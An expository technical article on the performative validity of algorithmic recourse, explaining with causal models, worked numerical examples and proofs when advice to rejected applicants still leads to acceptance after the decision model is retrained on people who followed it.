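# Performative validity of recourse: does recommended action still work after the model is retrained on the people who followed it?

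## Recourse, retraining, and the difference between causes and effects

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person rejected by a decision model about what they could change to be accepted when they reapply. For example, they could save more before their next loan application or gain another qualification before their next job application. Much of the research on recourse treats the model as fixed. However, organisations retrain their models on newer records, which include people who followed the advice once enough of them have done so. Advice that was correct for the old model can then be wrong for the new one, possibly because people followed it.

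*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In the company's past data, applicants who got interviews often had a master's degree in software engineering or were self-taught and active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A rejected applicant might therefore be advised either to earn the degree or to make regular "commits" (saved changes to a project's code) on GitHub.

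The degree teaches software engineering, so people who earn it become better candidates, and a model retrained on their records will probably still favor it. Commits are easy to fake, because standalone tools can generate them every day without any programming. If many applicants use such tools, many weak programmers will have busy profiles, and GitHub activity will no longer predict ability in the new data. A follower, meaning a rejected applicant who carries out the recommended action and reapplies, is then judged by a retrained model that gives no weight to the commits they added. König and colleagues call recourse "performative" because it changes the data in this way, and "performatively valid" if followers do not lose their acceptance as a result.

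### The score, the threshold and the optimal predictor

Write x for an applicant's features, here the degree and the level of GitHub activity, and L for the outcome that the company cares about: L = 1 if the applicant is qualified and L = 0 if not. The model's score is the probability

h(x) = P(L = 1 | X = x),

which is the fraction of qualified people among all applicants with the profile x. The model accepts an applicant if h(x) ≥ t, where t is the decision threshold. At t = 0.5 the company interviews everyone who is at least as likely to be qualified as not.

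A real model estimates h(x) with some error. The theory of performative validity ignores this error and assumes the optimal predictor, also called the Bayes predictor, which gives the true probability for every profile. When errors of both kinds count equally and t = 0.5, no other rule that uses the same features makes fewer mistakes on average. The assumption is strong, but it means that any change in the predictor after retraining comes from a change in the population, not from a small sample or a poor algorithm.

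The score describes a group, so other people's behaviour can change it. Suppose the old records contain 100 applicants with no degree and a busy GitHub profile, of whom 70 are qualified (these numbers are invented). The score for that profile is 0.7, so the model accepts it at a threshold of t = 0.5. Then 100 followers reach the same profile with automated commits, and only 10 of them are qualified. The pooled records now contain 80 qualified people out of 200, so the score falls to 0.4 and the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile, including self-taught programmers who never used a commit tool.

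Suppose also that 65 out of 100 earlier applicants with a degree and a quiet profile are qualified. If 100 followers earn the degree and 65 of them are qualified, the score stays at 0.65 and the model keeps accepting them. This assumes that the degree helps followers become qualified as much as it helped earlier graduates. It may not, because people who first applied without a degree can differ from earlier graduates in ways that the records do not show.

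### Structural causal models and interventions

The degree and the GitHub profile both predict qualification, and a table of past applicants does not by itself reveal why one is safer advice than the other. That takes a causal model. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that computes the variable from its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. For the job applicant it could read:

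D := U_D (degree)

Y := f(D, U_Y) (level of qualification, with L = 1 if Y ≥ 0)

G := g(Y, U_G) (GitHub activity)

The sign ":=" marks a one-way assignment. The background factor U_Y might be the applicant's capacity to learn alone, and U_G their enthusiasm for coding in public. The model's causal graph is D → Y → G, where each arrow points from a variable to one it directly influences. The degree is a cause of the outcome. GitHub activity is an effect variable, meaning that the outcome influences it.

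An intervention, written do(a), represents an action. It replaces the equation of the feature that the person acts on with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(D = 1), the applicant earns the degree, the second equation produces a new level of qualification, and the third produces new GitHub activity to match. The intervention do(G = high) replaces only the third equation. The equation for Y does not contain G, so the applicant is as qualified as before.

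*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) simulates a version of this case. The probability of senior-level skill is σ(−10 + 3E + 4D), where E is programming experience, D is the education level from 0 to 3, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A person with E = 2 and D = 0 has a probability of about 2%. One more level of education raises it to 50%, and a second to 98%. The number of commits is not in the formula, so making more commits does not raise the probability.

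When someone applies twice, we need to distinguish background factors that stay the same from those that may change. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam, hears that attending office hours would help, and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is the same both times, but sleep and stress may differ. A background factor is persistent if it keeps its value after recourse, as ability does here, and resampled if its value is drawn again for the second attempt.

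### Three methods of recommending a change

A counterfactual explanation (CE) is the cheapest change to the features that flips the decision. If c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from the profile x to the profile x′, the method solves

minimise c(x, x′) over x′, subject to h(x′) ≥ t.

A counterfactual explanation (CE) treats features as if a person could change each one separately. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example in which this makes the recommended raise much larger than necessary. A bank approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. A CE would suggest raising salary to $100,000 or savings to $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising salary to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough for approval because $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.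 The recommended change can also be too small. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender looks at income minus spending, and spending rises by α for every extra unit of income. An applicant who is 0.5 short needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α), not 0.5, and if α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

Causal recourse (CR), which Karimi and colleagues proposed as the remedy, searches over actions instead of profiles:

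minimise c(x, a) over a, subject to P(h(Xᵖ) ≥ t | x, do(a)) ≥ r.

Here Xᵖ is the person's profile after the action and all its consequences, and r is the probability of success that the recommendation should reach. The probability r is separate from the model's threshold t. CR accounts for the causal links between features, but its target is still the model's decision.

Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) replaces the decision with the outcome:

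minimise c(x, a) over a, subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ r,

where Lᵖ is the person's true outcome after the action. CE and CR may tell an applicant to change any feature within their control, including GitHub activity. ICR recommends changes to causes only. The reason is short: every action costs something, an action on an effect variable cannot improve the outcome, and so the cheapest adequate action never includes one.

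A forerunner of ICR, from König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, required an action to improve both the prediction and the outcome. ICR drops the requirement about the prediction, on the ground that nobody should withhold a real route to improvement merely because the current model fails to recognise it. That leaves open whether a person who improves also gets in. König and colleagues answer with a bound. Let γ be the probability that a follower improves, and suppose that followers' scores average γ, as they do if the model is accurate for them. Rejected followers score at most t and accepted ones at most 1, so if a fraction η of followers gets in, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranged, this is

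η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of followers get in.

### What the recommender has to know

CR and ICR each come in two versions. The individualised version needs the full structural causal model and infers the person's background factors from their own record. In the loan example, someone who earns $75,000 would save $22,500 under the 30% rule. This applicant has saved $25,000, so their background factor is $2,500. Inferring this value is called abduction. The next step, action, sets the salary to $85,000 and leaves the background factor unchanged. The last step, prediction, uses the equation to calculate savings of $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, the figure that secured the loan above.

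The subpopulation version needs only the causal graph and data from which to estimate average effects. It predicts what the action does for people who share the applicant's values for the features that the action cannot affect. Savings depend on salary, so this applicant's savings drop out of the calculation. If background factors are symmetric around zero and r is 0.5, the recommended salary s must satisfy s + 5 × 0.3s = $225,000. This gives $90,000 instead of $85,000, and the difference is due to what the method does not know about the applicant. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced both versions for CR and found the same pattern in a simulated loan model. With a logistic regression as the classifier and the true equations available, individualised actions had an average cost of 15.8%, measured against the range of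 each feature, and subpopulation actions 22.0%.

In the interview example, when the action is to earn a degree, the individualised version uses a GitHub profile with little activity as evidence about the applicant's hidden capacity to learn alone. The subpopulation version can't use the profile, because earning the degree would change it.

The extra precision requires knowledge that is rarely available. Karimi and colleagues constructed two causal models that agree on all observational data and on the result of every experiment, yet predict different results for the same individual. So in general, no amount of data can guarantee individualised recourse when the action affects other features. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes this as a trade-off in which questions about individuals require stronger assumptions than questions about groups, and many of the assumptions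 cannot be tested directly. The causal graph itself may also be uncertain. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a mortgage applicant for whom the data cannot establish whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, so to be safe the applicant has to change both savings and debt, which takes somewhat more effort. This uncertainty is an even more serious problem for ICR, which needs to know which features cause the outcome.

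### Gaming and improvement

An action is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it changes the outcome. Automated commits are gaming. So is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The distinction comes from strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to the models that judge them. In that field, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a well-designed linear scoring rule can lead rational people to put their effort into real improvement, as recounted in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026). *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), drawing on earlier work, adds that this requires some form of improvement to raise the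 score more per unit of effort than every form of gaming.

Applicants who follow a recourse recommendation may game the model without intending to. In the simulated skill data of König and colleagues, one level of education costs as much as 50,000 commits. CE and CR therefore recommended changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, and practically none of the applicants became qualified, but the original model still accepted them. Under individualised ICR with a 95% target, 98% became qualified and 98% were accepted, but the average cost was 11.23, against 0.11 for the corresponding version of CR. An applicant who will face only the original model has good reason to prefer CR. For applicants, the case for ICR depends on what happens when the model changes.

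The same paper gives an example of such a change. A hospital admits visitors if a model predicts from their vaccination status and symptoms that they don't have Covid. Symptoms are an effect of infection, and suppressing them is easier than getting vaccinated, so CR recommends cough drops. These don't change whether anyone is infected, and the model's accuracy for the people who follow the advice drops from about 95% to about 5%. After retraining on equal numbers of old and new records, the model rejects unvaccinated people whether or not they have symptoms, so the cough drops now help only people who were already vaccinated.

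CR does not always amount to gaming. In another simulation, every feature was a cause, which left nothing to game, and between 43% and 49% of the people who followed CR improved. The figure is close to half because CR recommends only enough change to bring the score to the threshold, which was 0.5. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when the model's task is itself morally questionable.

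A failed recommendation hurts the person who followed it far more than the decision-maker. A master's degree takes years and often a lot of money, and even an easier action can take months that the person could have spent on something more useful. The person also acted on what looked like an offer. If the company promises to honour its advice even when following it only games the model, it will have to interview people it knows are unqualified. Without such a promise, the applicant bears all the risk that the model will change before they reapply.

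## What performative validity requires, whatever the amount of new data

How much the model changes before an applicant reapplies depends partly on how many other people took the same advice, which the applicant can't know. Ten followers among ten thousand records will hardly alter the retrained model, but its decisions may be quite different if half of the records come from followers. König and colleagues therefore count recourse as performatively valid only if it still works after retraining, however many followers are in the data.

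### The retraining mixture and the definition

Once followers reapply, a company has pre-recourse data, which describe applicants before anyone acted on a recommendation, and post-recourse data, which describe followers after they acted. König and colleagues treat the retraining data as a weighted mixture:

P(Lᵐ = l, Xᵐ = x) = α · P(L = l, X = x) + (1 − α) · P(Lᵖ = l, Xᵖ = x | L̂ = 0).

The left side is the probability that a random record from the mixture (superscript m) has the profile x and the outcome l. The first term on the right describes all the original applicants, accepted and rejected. The second describes followers, whose features and outcome after acting carry the superscript p. L̂ is the original model's decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the condition L̂ = 0 limits the second term to rejected applicants. The formula applies when all of them carry out the recommendation.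 Their old records stay in the data, so a person can appear once with the old profile and once with the new one.

The weight α belongs to the old data. The post-recourse share, s = 1 − α, is the fraction of the retraining data that comes from followers. The optimal predictor for the mixture gives the new decision rule:

L̂ᵐ(x) = 1 if P(Lᵐ = 1 | Xᵐ = x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the same threshold as before. For a model h and a set of profiles 𝒳′, a recourse method is performatively valid if

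L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x) for every x in 𝒳′ and every α in [0, 1].

The strictest choice of 𝒳′ is the set of all profiles. This is also the natural choice for a company that cannot predict which profiles people will have after following its recommendations.

Both sides of the inequality are 0 or 1, so it fails only when the original model accepts x and the retrained model rejects it. If the original model rejects x, the right side is 0 and the condition holds whatever the retrained model's decision. This matters for CR and ICR, which guarantee success only with some probability r, because the condition does not cover followers whom the original model still rejects. A method whose advice never got anyone accepted would be performatively valid, because no follower would reach a profile where the condition could fail. Performative validity is therefore needed in addition to the ordinary requirement that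 the advice should work on the current model.

The condition also protects people who never received a recommendation, such as the self-taught programmers with busy GitHub profiles, because the retrained model gives them the same prediction as followers with the same profile.

### Why only the followers' success rate matters

The definition ranges over infinitely many mixtures, but at any one profile it reduces to a single comparison. Let p be the frequency of the profile x among all original applicants, P(X = x), and q its frequency among followers, P(Xᵖ = x | L̂ = 0). Let g(x) be the success rate of the followers who land there, P(Lᵖ = 1 | Xᵖ = x, L̂ = 0). In the mixture, the fraction of records that have the profile x is (1 − s)p + sq, and the fraction that have it together with a good outcome is (1 − s)p·h(x) + sq·g(x). The retrained probability is the second divided by the first:

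hₛ(x) = [(1 − s)p·h(x) + sq·g(x)] / [(1 − s)p + sq].

This is a weighted average, (1 − w)·h(x) + w·g(x), with the weight

w = sq / [(1 − s)p + sq],

which is the proportion of followers among the records with the profile x. If both groups occur at x, w rises steadily from 0 to 1 as s does, and the retrained probability moves from h(x) to g(x) without ever turning back.

Now take a profile that the original model accepts, so that h(x) ≥ t. If g(x) ≥ t as well, an average of the two cannot fall below t, and the retrained model accepts x at every share. If g(x) < t, training on followers alone gives the probability g(x) and a rejection, and since hₛ(x) changes continuously with s, some shares below 1 give a rejection too. Where no follower lands, q and w are 0 and the probability stays at h(x). Recourse is therefore performatively valid exactly when g(x) ≥ t at every accepted profile where followers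 land. Training on followers alone is the worst case, and advice that survives it survives every other share. (For a feature such as income, where hardly any two people have exactly the same value, p and q are densities instead of frequencies and the algebra is the same.)

Followers only have to be good enough to meet the threshold, even if they are not as good as the earlier applicants with the same profile. But g(x) is an average over everyone who arrives at x, by whatever route, so a follower who became qualified can still be rejected because most others who reached that profile did not become qualified.

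### The share at which the decision flips

When g(x) < t, the advice works until followers make up too much of the data. Setting hₛ(x) equal to t and rearranging gives

(1 − s)·p·(h − t) = s·q·(t − g),

and solving for s gives the critical share

s* = p(h − t) / [p(h − t) + q(t − g)].

The quantity p(h − t) is the surplus that earlier applicants contribute above the threshold, and q(t − g) is the shortfall that followers contribute below it. At s* the two cancel, so the retrained probability is exactly t and the model still accepts the profile. Above s* the model rejects it.

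Suppose 10% of the original applicants have a certain profile, and 70% of these are qualified. Among followers, 20% end up with that profile, and 40% of those are qualified. With t = 0.5, the surplus is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 and the shortfall is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so s* = 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. The results for a retraining set of 1,000 records are as follows.

| Post-recourse share | Earlier applicants with the profile (qualified) | Followers with the profile (qualified) | Retrained probability | Decision |
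|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 (70) | 0 | 0.70 | accept |
| 30% | 70 (49) | 60 (24) | 0.56 | accept |
| 50% | 50 (35) | 100 (40) | 0.50 | accept |
| 60% | 40 (28) | 120 (48) | 0.475 | reject |
| 100% | 0 | 200 (80) | 0.40 | reject |

Followers make up a larger share of the records with this profile than of the whole data, because they are twice as likely as the original applicants to have it. If they are 30% of the whole data, they make up 46% of those records.

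A company that retrained at 30% and compared the old and new decisions would find nothing wrong at this profile. It would learn more by checking followers separately, since only 24 of 60 (40%) succeeded, which is already below the threshold. With so few people, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a true rate of 50% can't be ruled out, but the company would at least have a warning before the decision flipped.

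### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

The critical share depends on h − t, the margin by which the original model accepts the profile. Advice that minimizes the effort required makes this margin as small as possible. If h is 0.51 instead of 0.70 in the example, with everything else unchanged, the surplus shrinks from 0.02 to 0.001 and s* falls from 50% to just under 5%. At h = t there is no surplus, so any positive share of followers flips the decision if their success rate is below t.

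Counterfactual explanations lead to this situation. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that if the effort required rises steadily along the straight line from the old profile to the new one, the accepted profile that takes the least effort always lies on the decision boundary. If it lay further inside, the person could stop earlier and still be accepted. Features that come in whole units, such as a master's degree, are an exception, because the smallest possible change may take the person past the boundary. Some newer methods also look for realistic profiles and may recommend one beyond the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues point out that these methods consider how common a profile is, not how likely people with that profile are to have a good outcome, so any extra margin is accidental. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) likewise describes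 most recourse algorithms as placing people close to the boundary, where a small error in following the advice can lead to rejection even if the model never changes.

Crowding makes matters worse because advice of this kind sends many people to profiles that may have been rare before, which raises q relative to p. If 2% of the original applicants but 80% of the followers have the profile in the example, s* is again just under 5%, even with h back at 0.70.

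Whether a small margin does harm depends on g(x), for which Fokkema and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features have the success rate of their new profile, so g(x) = h(x) and retraining doesn't change the score. In the "defiant" case, people keep the success rate of their old profile. The original model rejected all of them, so each had a probability below t, and g(x), an average of those probabilities, is also below t. Defiant followers therefore make the advice invalid wherever they land. Recommending a larger change only delays the failure. With h = 0.90 in the example, s* rises to two thirds, but it can never reach 1.

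Most real advice probably falls somewhere in between. Let λ be the degree of compliance, so that g = λh + (1 − λ)h₀, where h₀ is the followers' average probability before they acted. Then g ≥ t requires

λ ≥ (t − h₀)/(h − h₀).

For h₀ = 0.3 and t = 0.5, a recommendation that brings people to h = 0.7 is valid if they gain at least half the improvement their new profile suggests. One that stops at the decision boundary, h = 0.5, is valid only if they gain all of it, so it fails if followers turn out even slightly worse than earlier applicants with the same features.

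### Performative stability and performative optimality

Performative validity is a relative of two older ideas, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced for models that influence the data on which their owners later judge them. Their central device is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the population D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from using that model. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, for example by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

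θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ),

and a model θ_PS is performatively stable if

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and E is the average over the population. The first line evaluates each candidate model on the population that model would produce. The second evaluates all candidates on the population the stable model has already produced, and none does better on it than the stable model. Retraining a stable model on the data from its own use returns the same model.

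Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so when ε is positive, raising the forecast also raises the true probability. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Let μ and ε both be 0.2. For X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

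The optimal model in this example would change if it were retrained. Refitting it to the data produced under its own use lowers the forecast from 83% to 77%, so if the acceptance threshold were 80%, a case with X = 1 would go from accepted to rejected. Optimality therefore does not guarantee applicants that a decision will last. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

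Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The test in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) is to collect data while the model is in use, find the best model for those data, and check whether the current one is at least as good. Checking optimality requires a comparison with the populations that all the other models would have produced, which nobody has observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model generates never contradict it.

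### From stability to validity, and why not back again

Stability implies performative validity, as König and colleagues remark, and the weighted average shows why. Suppose the model is the probability h itself, the distribution map is the mixture at some share s above 0, and the true probability minimises the loss, as it does for squared error. Retraining returns h only if hₛ(x) = h(x) at every profile in the data. Where followers land, w is positive, so this requires g(x) = h(x). That equation does not contain s, so a model that is stable at one positive share is stable at every positive share. Where followers land at an accepted profile, g(x) = h(x) ≥ t, which is enough for validity.

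The original definition concerns models with a fixed set of adjustable parameters, whereas the optimal predictor can take any value at any profile. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, closes this gap by defining stability relative to any class of predictors, although the paper's theorems cover only predictions that influence outcomes and leave features unchanged. One of those theorems shows that a predictor can be stable, because it perfectly matches the outcomes it brings about, and still explain none of the variation between people. Recourse has a milder version of this problem. If every follower is compliant and moves to the boundary at t = 0.5, the model is stable and the advice is valid, but only half of the followers are qualified. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the error rate of an optimal classifier rises in this case. The model may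 have rejected these people with 90% confidence, but after they follow its advice, its predictions about them can be no better than a coin toss.

Performative validity does not imply stability. Take a profile with h = 0.6, g = 0.8 and t = 0.5. Any positive share of followers raises the retrained probability, to 0.7 if half the people at the profile are followers. The model changes, so it is not stable, but everyone with this profile stays accepted. Stability can also fail at profiles that don't affect validity, for instance when followers end up at a rejected profile and turn out somewhat better or worse than the people who were there before. König and colleagues chose validity, the weaker condition, because applicants care about whether they are accepted, and a changed score that leads to the same decision does not harm them.

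Weakening stability in the same way, so that retraining need only leave the accept/reject rule unchanged, is not enough if the rule is checked at a single share below 100%. In the table above, the rule at that profile is the same at 0%, 30% and 50%, but different at 60%. An unchanged rule at 30% therefore shows that the advice still works at that share, but it may fail after the next few hundred followers. At 100%, the data consist of followers alone, and an unchanged rule does guarantee validity at all other shares.

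Performative optimality has a counterpart in recourse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well, learning (fitting the population as it is) and steering (pushing it to where prediction is easier). König and colleagues suggest that a company could steer applicants towards profiles that the current model rejects and the retrained one will accept. With p and q as in the table, h = 0.4 and g = 0.8, such a profile becomes acceptable once followers make up about 14% of the data. The definition of performative validity excludes these cases, and the first people to follow such advice would be relying on a model that does not exist yet. König and colleagues also warn that steering may conflict with the applicants' own goals.

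### The assumptions behind the definition

The definition rests on four assumptions: a single round of recourse, an optimal refit, a fixed threshold and observed outcomes.

"Every share" covers any number of people who followed the original model's advice, but not people who follow later advice. After retraining, the company gives new advice based on the new model, and the people who follow it change the data again. König and colleagues leave this to future work. Whether repeated retraining eventually stabilizes is a separate question from whether the original advice still works after the first update.

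The threshold t stays the same throughout. That fits a lender that approves everyone above a certain probability of repayment. It does not fit a university with a fixed number of places, where the cutoff can rise even if the scoring model stays the same (Jabbari, 2026, *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*). A company may also move the threshold for its own reasons. Fokkema and colleagues find that a company that anticipates the extra errors from recourse has an incentive to choose a classifier that cancels the effect of the advice.

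The reduction to g(x) ≥ t relies on the optimal refit, where the score at a profile depends only on the people who have that profile. Practical models share information between profiles. Suppose that a decision tree gives two equally common profiles a single score. At the first, 70% of earlier applicants and 70% of followers are qualified. At the second, 60% of earlier applicants and 20% of followers are qualified. The original score is 0.65, and the tree accepts both profiles. If followers are also split evenly between the two, a tree with the same grouping trained only on followers scores both at 0.45 and rejects them, even though the success rate of followers at the first profile is well above the threshold. König and colleagues also cite earlier findings that retraining on the same data can invalidate recourse, because training does not always produce the same model.

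The last assumption is that the company eventually learns the outcome for everyone in the mixture, which it usually doesn't. Banks do not observe whether the people they turned down would have repaid, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, and employers seldom find out how good the applicants they never interviewed were. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone has a good outcome, 90% of people have the feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. A model with one parameter θ between 0 and B accepts a person if θx ≥ 0. With complete data the best choice is θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But any model with θ above 0 accepts only people with x = 1, and retraining on their outcomes alone pushes θ to B. The model keeps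 rejecting 90% of the population even though everyone qualifies, and this happens without anyone changing their behaviour.

For the optimal predictor, the damage is smaller at first. If the model alone decides, it accepts everyone with an accepted profile, so the company sees the outcomes of earlier applicants and the first followers at exactly the profiles where validity is in question. These outcomes are less reliable if people overrule the model using information missing from the records, because the outcomes then come from a selected group. The problem is greater once the retrained model rejects a profile. The company then gets no new outcomes from that profile, so it cannot discover that later followers, who may have taken the advice more seriously or had better teachers, would have been good enough.

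## Proofs: the two sources of failure, and why changing effect variables fails

Whether advice still works after retraining depends on g(x), the success rate of people who reach an accepted profile x by following the advice. A company cannot measure g(x) before anyone has done so, so König and colleagues base their advance guarantee on the causal graph. They first prove that the scores of accepted profiles stay the same if knowing who acted on a recommendation would not help to predict outcomes. They then use the graph to work out when this condition holds.

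### When knowing who acted adds nothing

Let A be the action that the recourse method assigns to a person. Accepted applicants have nothing to change, so theirs is the empty action, do(∅). Proposition 5.1 of König and colleagues concerns retraining data that include some followers. In the notation used so far, it reads

hₛ(x) = h(x) at every accepted profile x ⇔ 1[A ≠ do(∅)] ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ.

1[A ≠ do(∅)] equals 1 for people who acted on advice and 0 for everyone else, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So the original and retrained probabilities agree at accepted profiles exactly when learning whether a person acted on advice does not change the estimate of their outcome, once their new features are known.

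To see why, take an accepted profile x. The retraining records with this profile come from original applicants and from followers. The decision depends only on the profile, so all the original applicants at x were accepted and did nothing. Since none of them were filtered out, their success rate is h(x). The followers' success rate is g(x). If knowing who acted doesn't help predict the outcome, the two rates are equal, and the retrained probability, their weighted average, is still h(x). Conversely, if the average equals h(x) and followers have any weight in it, then g(x) = h(x), and knowing who acted doesn't help.

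The proposition covers only accepted profiles because only accepted people do nothing. If the score at such a profile is unchanged, it is still at or above t, so validity follows. Validity requires only that g(x) ≥ t, which is a weaker condition than an unchanged score.

König and colleagues then give a stricter condition, A ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ, which involves the action itself, not just whether someone acted. Suppose that h(x) = 0.7 and that equal numbers of followers reach x by each of two routes, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. Their average is 0.7, so knowing that someone acted doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing which route they took does. The stricter condition excludes such coincidental cancellations. Its advantage is that anyone with the causal graph can check it without knowing any probabilities.

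### Two open paths in the causal graph

For someone who applies twice, the graph D → Y → G (degree, qualification, GitHub activity) needs a second copy, Dᵖ → Yᵖ → Gᵖ, for the time after the action. Arrows run from D and G to A, the recommended action, because the recommendation depends on the old profile, and from A to Dᵖ and Gᵖ, which the action may change. A persistent background factor has arrows into both copies. For example, U_Y, the ability to teach oneself, influences both Y and Yᵖ.

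A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent, if every path between them is closed. Observing a variable closes a path that passes straight through it (→ D →) or branches out from it (← D →). Where two arrows meet (→ G ←), the path is closed until someone observes G or something that G influences. For example, a busy GitHub profile can come from skill or from a commit tool. The two may be unrelated in the whole population, but among people with busy profiles, those who used a tool are less likely to be skilled.

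The retrained model has only the new features as inputs, so these are the observed variables. Theorem 5.2 of König and colleagues identifies two arrows that can leave a path open between the action and the new outcome:

- **A → Gᵖ: the advice changes an effect variable.** The open path is A → Gᵖ ← Yᵖ. This is the commit tool again. The new profile is busy because of the action, and someone who knew about the action would not take the profile as a sign of skill.
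- **G → A: the advice depends on an effect variable.** The open path is A ← G ← Y ← U_Y → Yᵖ. An applicant received the advice because their GitHub profile was quiet, a quiet profile suggests a low capacity to learn alone, and that capacity still affects them after they have earned the degree. The new profile may no longer reveal it.

Without these two arrows, every path is closed. The path A → Dᵖ → Yᵖ is closed because the new degree is an input to the model. Once the degree is known, whether the person earned it on advice makes no difference. The path A ← D → Y ← U_Y → Yᵖ is closed because two arrows meet at the old outcome, and the new record contains neither that outcome nor any of its effects. Advice may also change another cause of GitHub activity, such as free time, as long as the model has that variable as an input.

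The theorem assumes that there are no unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors that influence two or more of the variables. Without this assumption, recourse can fail even when no effect variable is involved. In an invented example, half of all applicants have a supportive family. All of these applicants earn a degree, and 70% are qualified. The other half have no degree, and 20% are qualified, but 45% would be if they earned one. The degree therefore helps. At t = 0.5 the model accepts people with a degree and advises everyone else to get one. Of those who follow the advice, 45% are then qualified, and the retrained model rejects all degree holders once followers make up more than two thirds of the data. In the graph, the hidden factor creates the path A → Dᵖ ← family → Yᵖ, which is open because the degree is observed. König and colleagues leave such cases to future work, although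 such hidden factors are probably common in hiring and lending.

Theorem 5.2 lists possible sources of failure. An open path does not guarantee that the action and the outcome are dependent, because influences along different paths can cancel, and König and colleagues claim only that a dependence may exist. Even if a dependence exists, the followers' success rate may still be at or above t. A company that finds one of the two arrows in its graph therefore no longer has a guarantee that its followers will be accepted, but it can't conclude that they will be rejected.

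Removing both arrows means that neither the decision model nor the recourse method may use effect variables. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, argue similarly for models that use only causes. People can influence such a model's predictions only by changing a cause, so they cannot game it through effect variables, and the relation between the outcome and its causes stays the same whatever they do. Kühne and colleagues also show that a model can keep some effect variables that nobody can manipulate, and that it then predicts at least as well as a model that uses only causes.

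That extension does not carry over to recourse. In the setting of Kühne and colleagues, each person responds to the model once, and nobody can change a cause in response to an effect variable, because the graph would then contain a cycle. In recourse, people apply twice, and between the two applications they can change a cause in response to an effect variable. For example, an applicant fails a supervised coding test, which they cannot fake, and is told to earn a degree. The test result determined who gets the advice, so the arrow from G to A remains.

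### Changing only effect variables when background factors persist

Suppose that a rejected applicant with the profile x′ changes nothing except their GitHub activity. The degree is the same as before, and so is U_Y if it is persistent. Hence Yᵖ = Y and Lᵖ = L: the people who were qualified before are still qualified, and nobody has joined them. These followers are "defiant" in the sense of Fokkema and colleagues, because they keep the success rate of their old profile. For those who arrive at an accepted profile x, this gives

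g(x) = average of h(x′) over the followers who moved from x′ to x,

which is below t, because the original model rejected all of them. If all the followers at x arrived in this way, the advice fails there once the post-recourse share exceeds the critical share s*.

In the causal model, people can become defiant followers without being lazy or dishonest. They may have done exactly what the company told them to do, but that action could not affect their qualification.

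The averaging step assumes that a follower's new profile gives no information about their ability beyond what the old one gave. This is true if the old profile determines the new one, as it does when the advice sets a single effect variable and no other variable changes. It can be false if one effect variable influences another. For example, more commits might attract comments from other programmers, and the comments might depend on how good the code is. Followers with favourable comments could then have a success rate above t, although followers as a whole could not, because their outcomes are the same as before.

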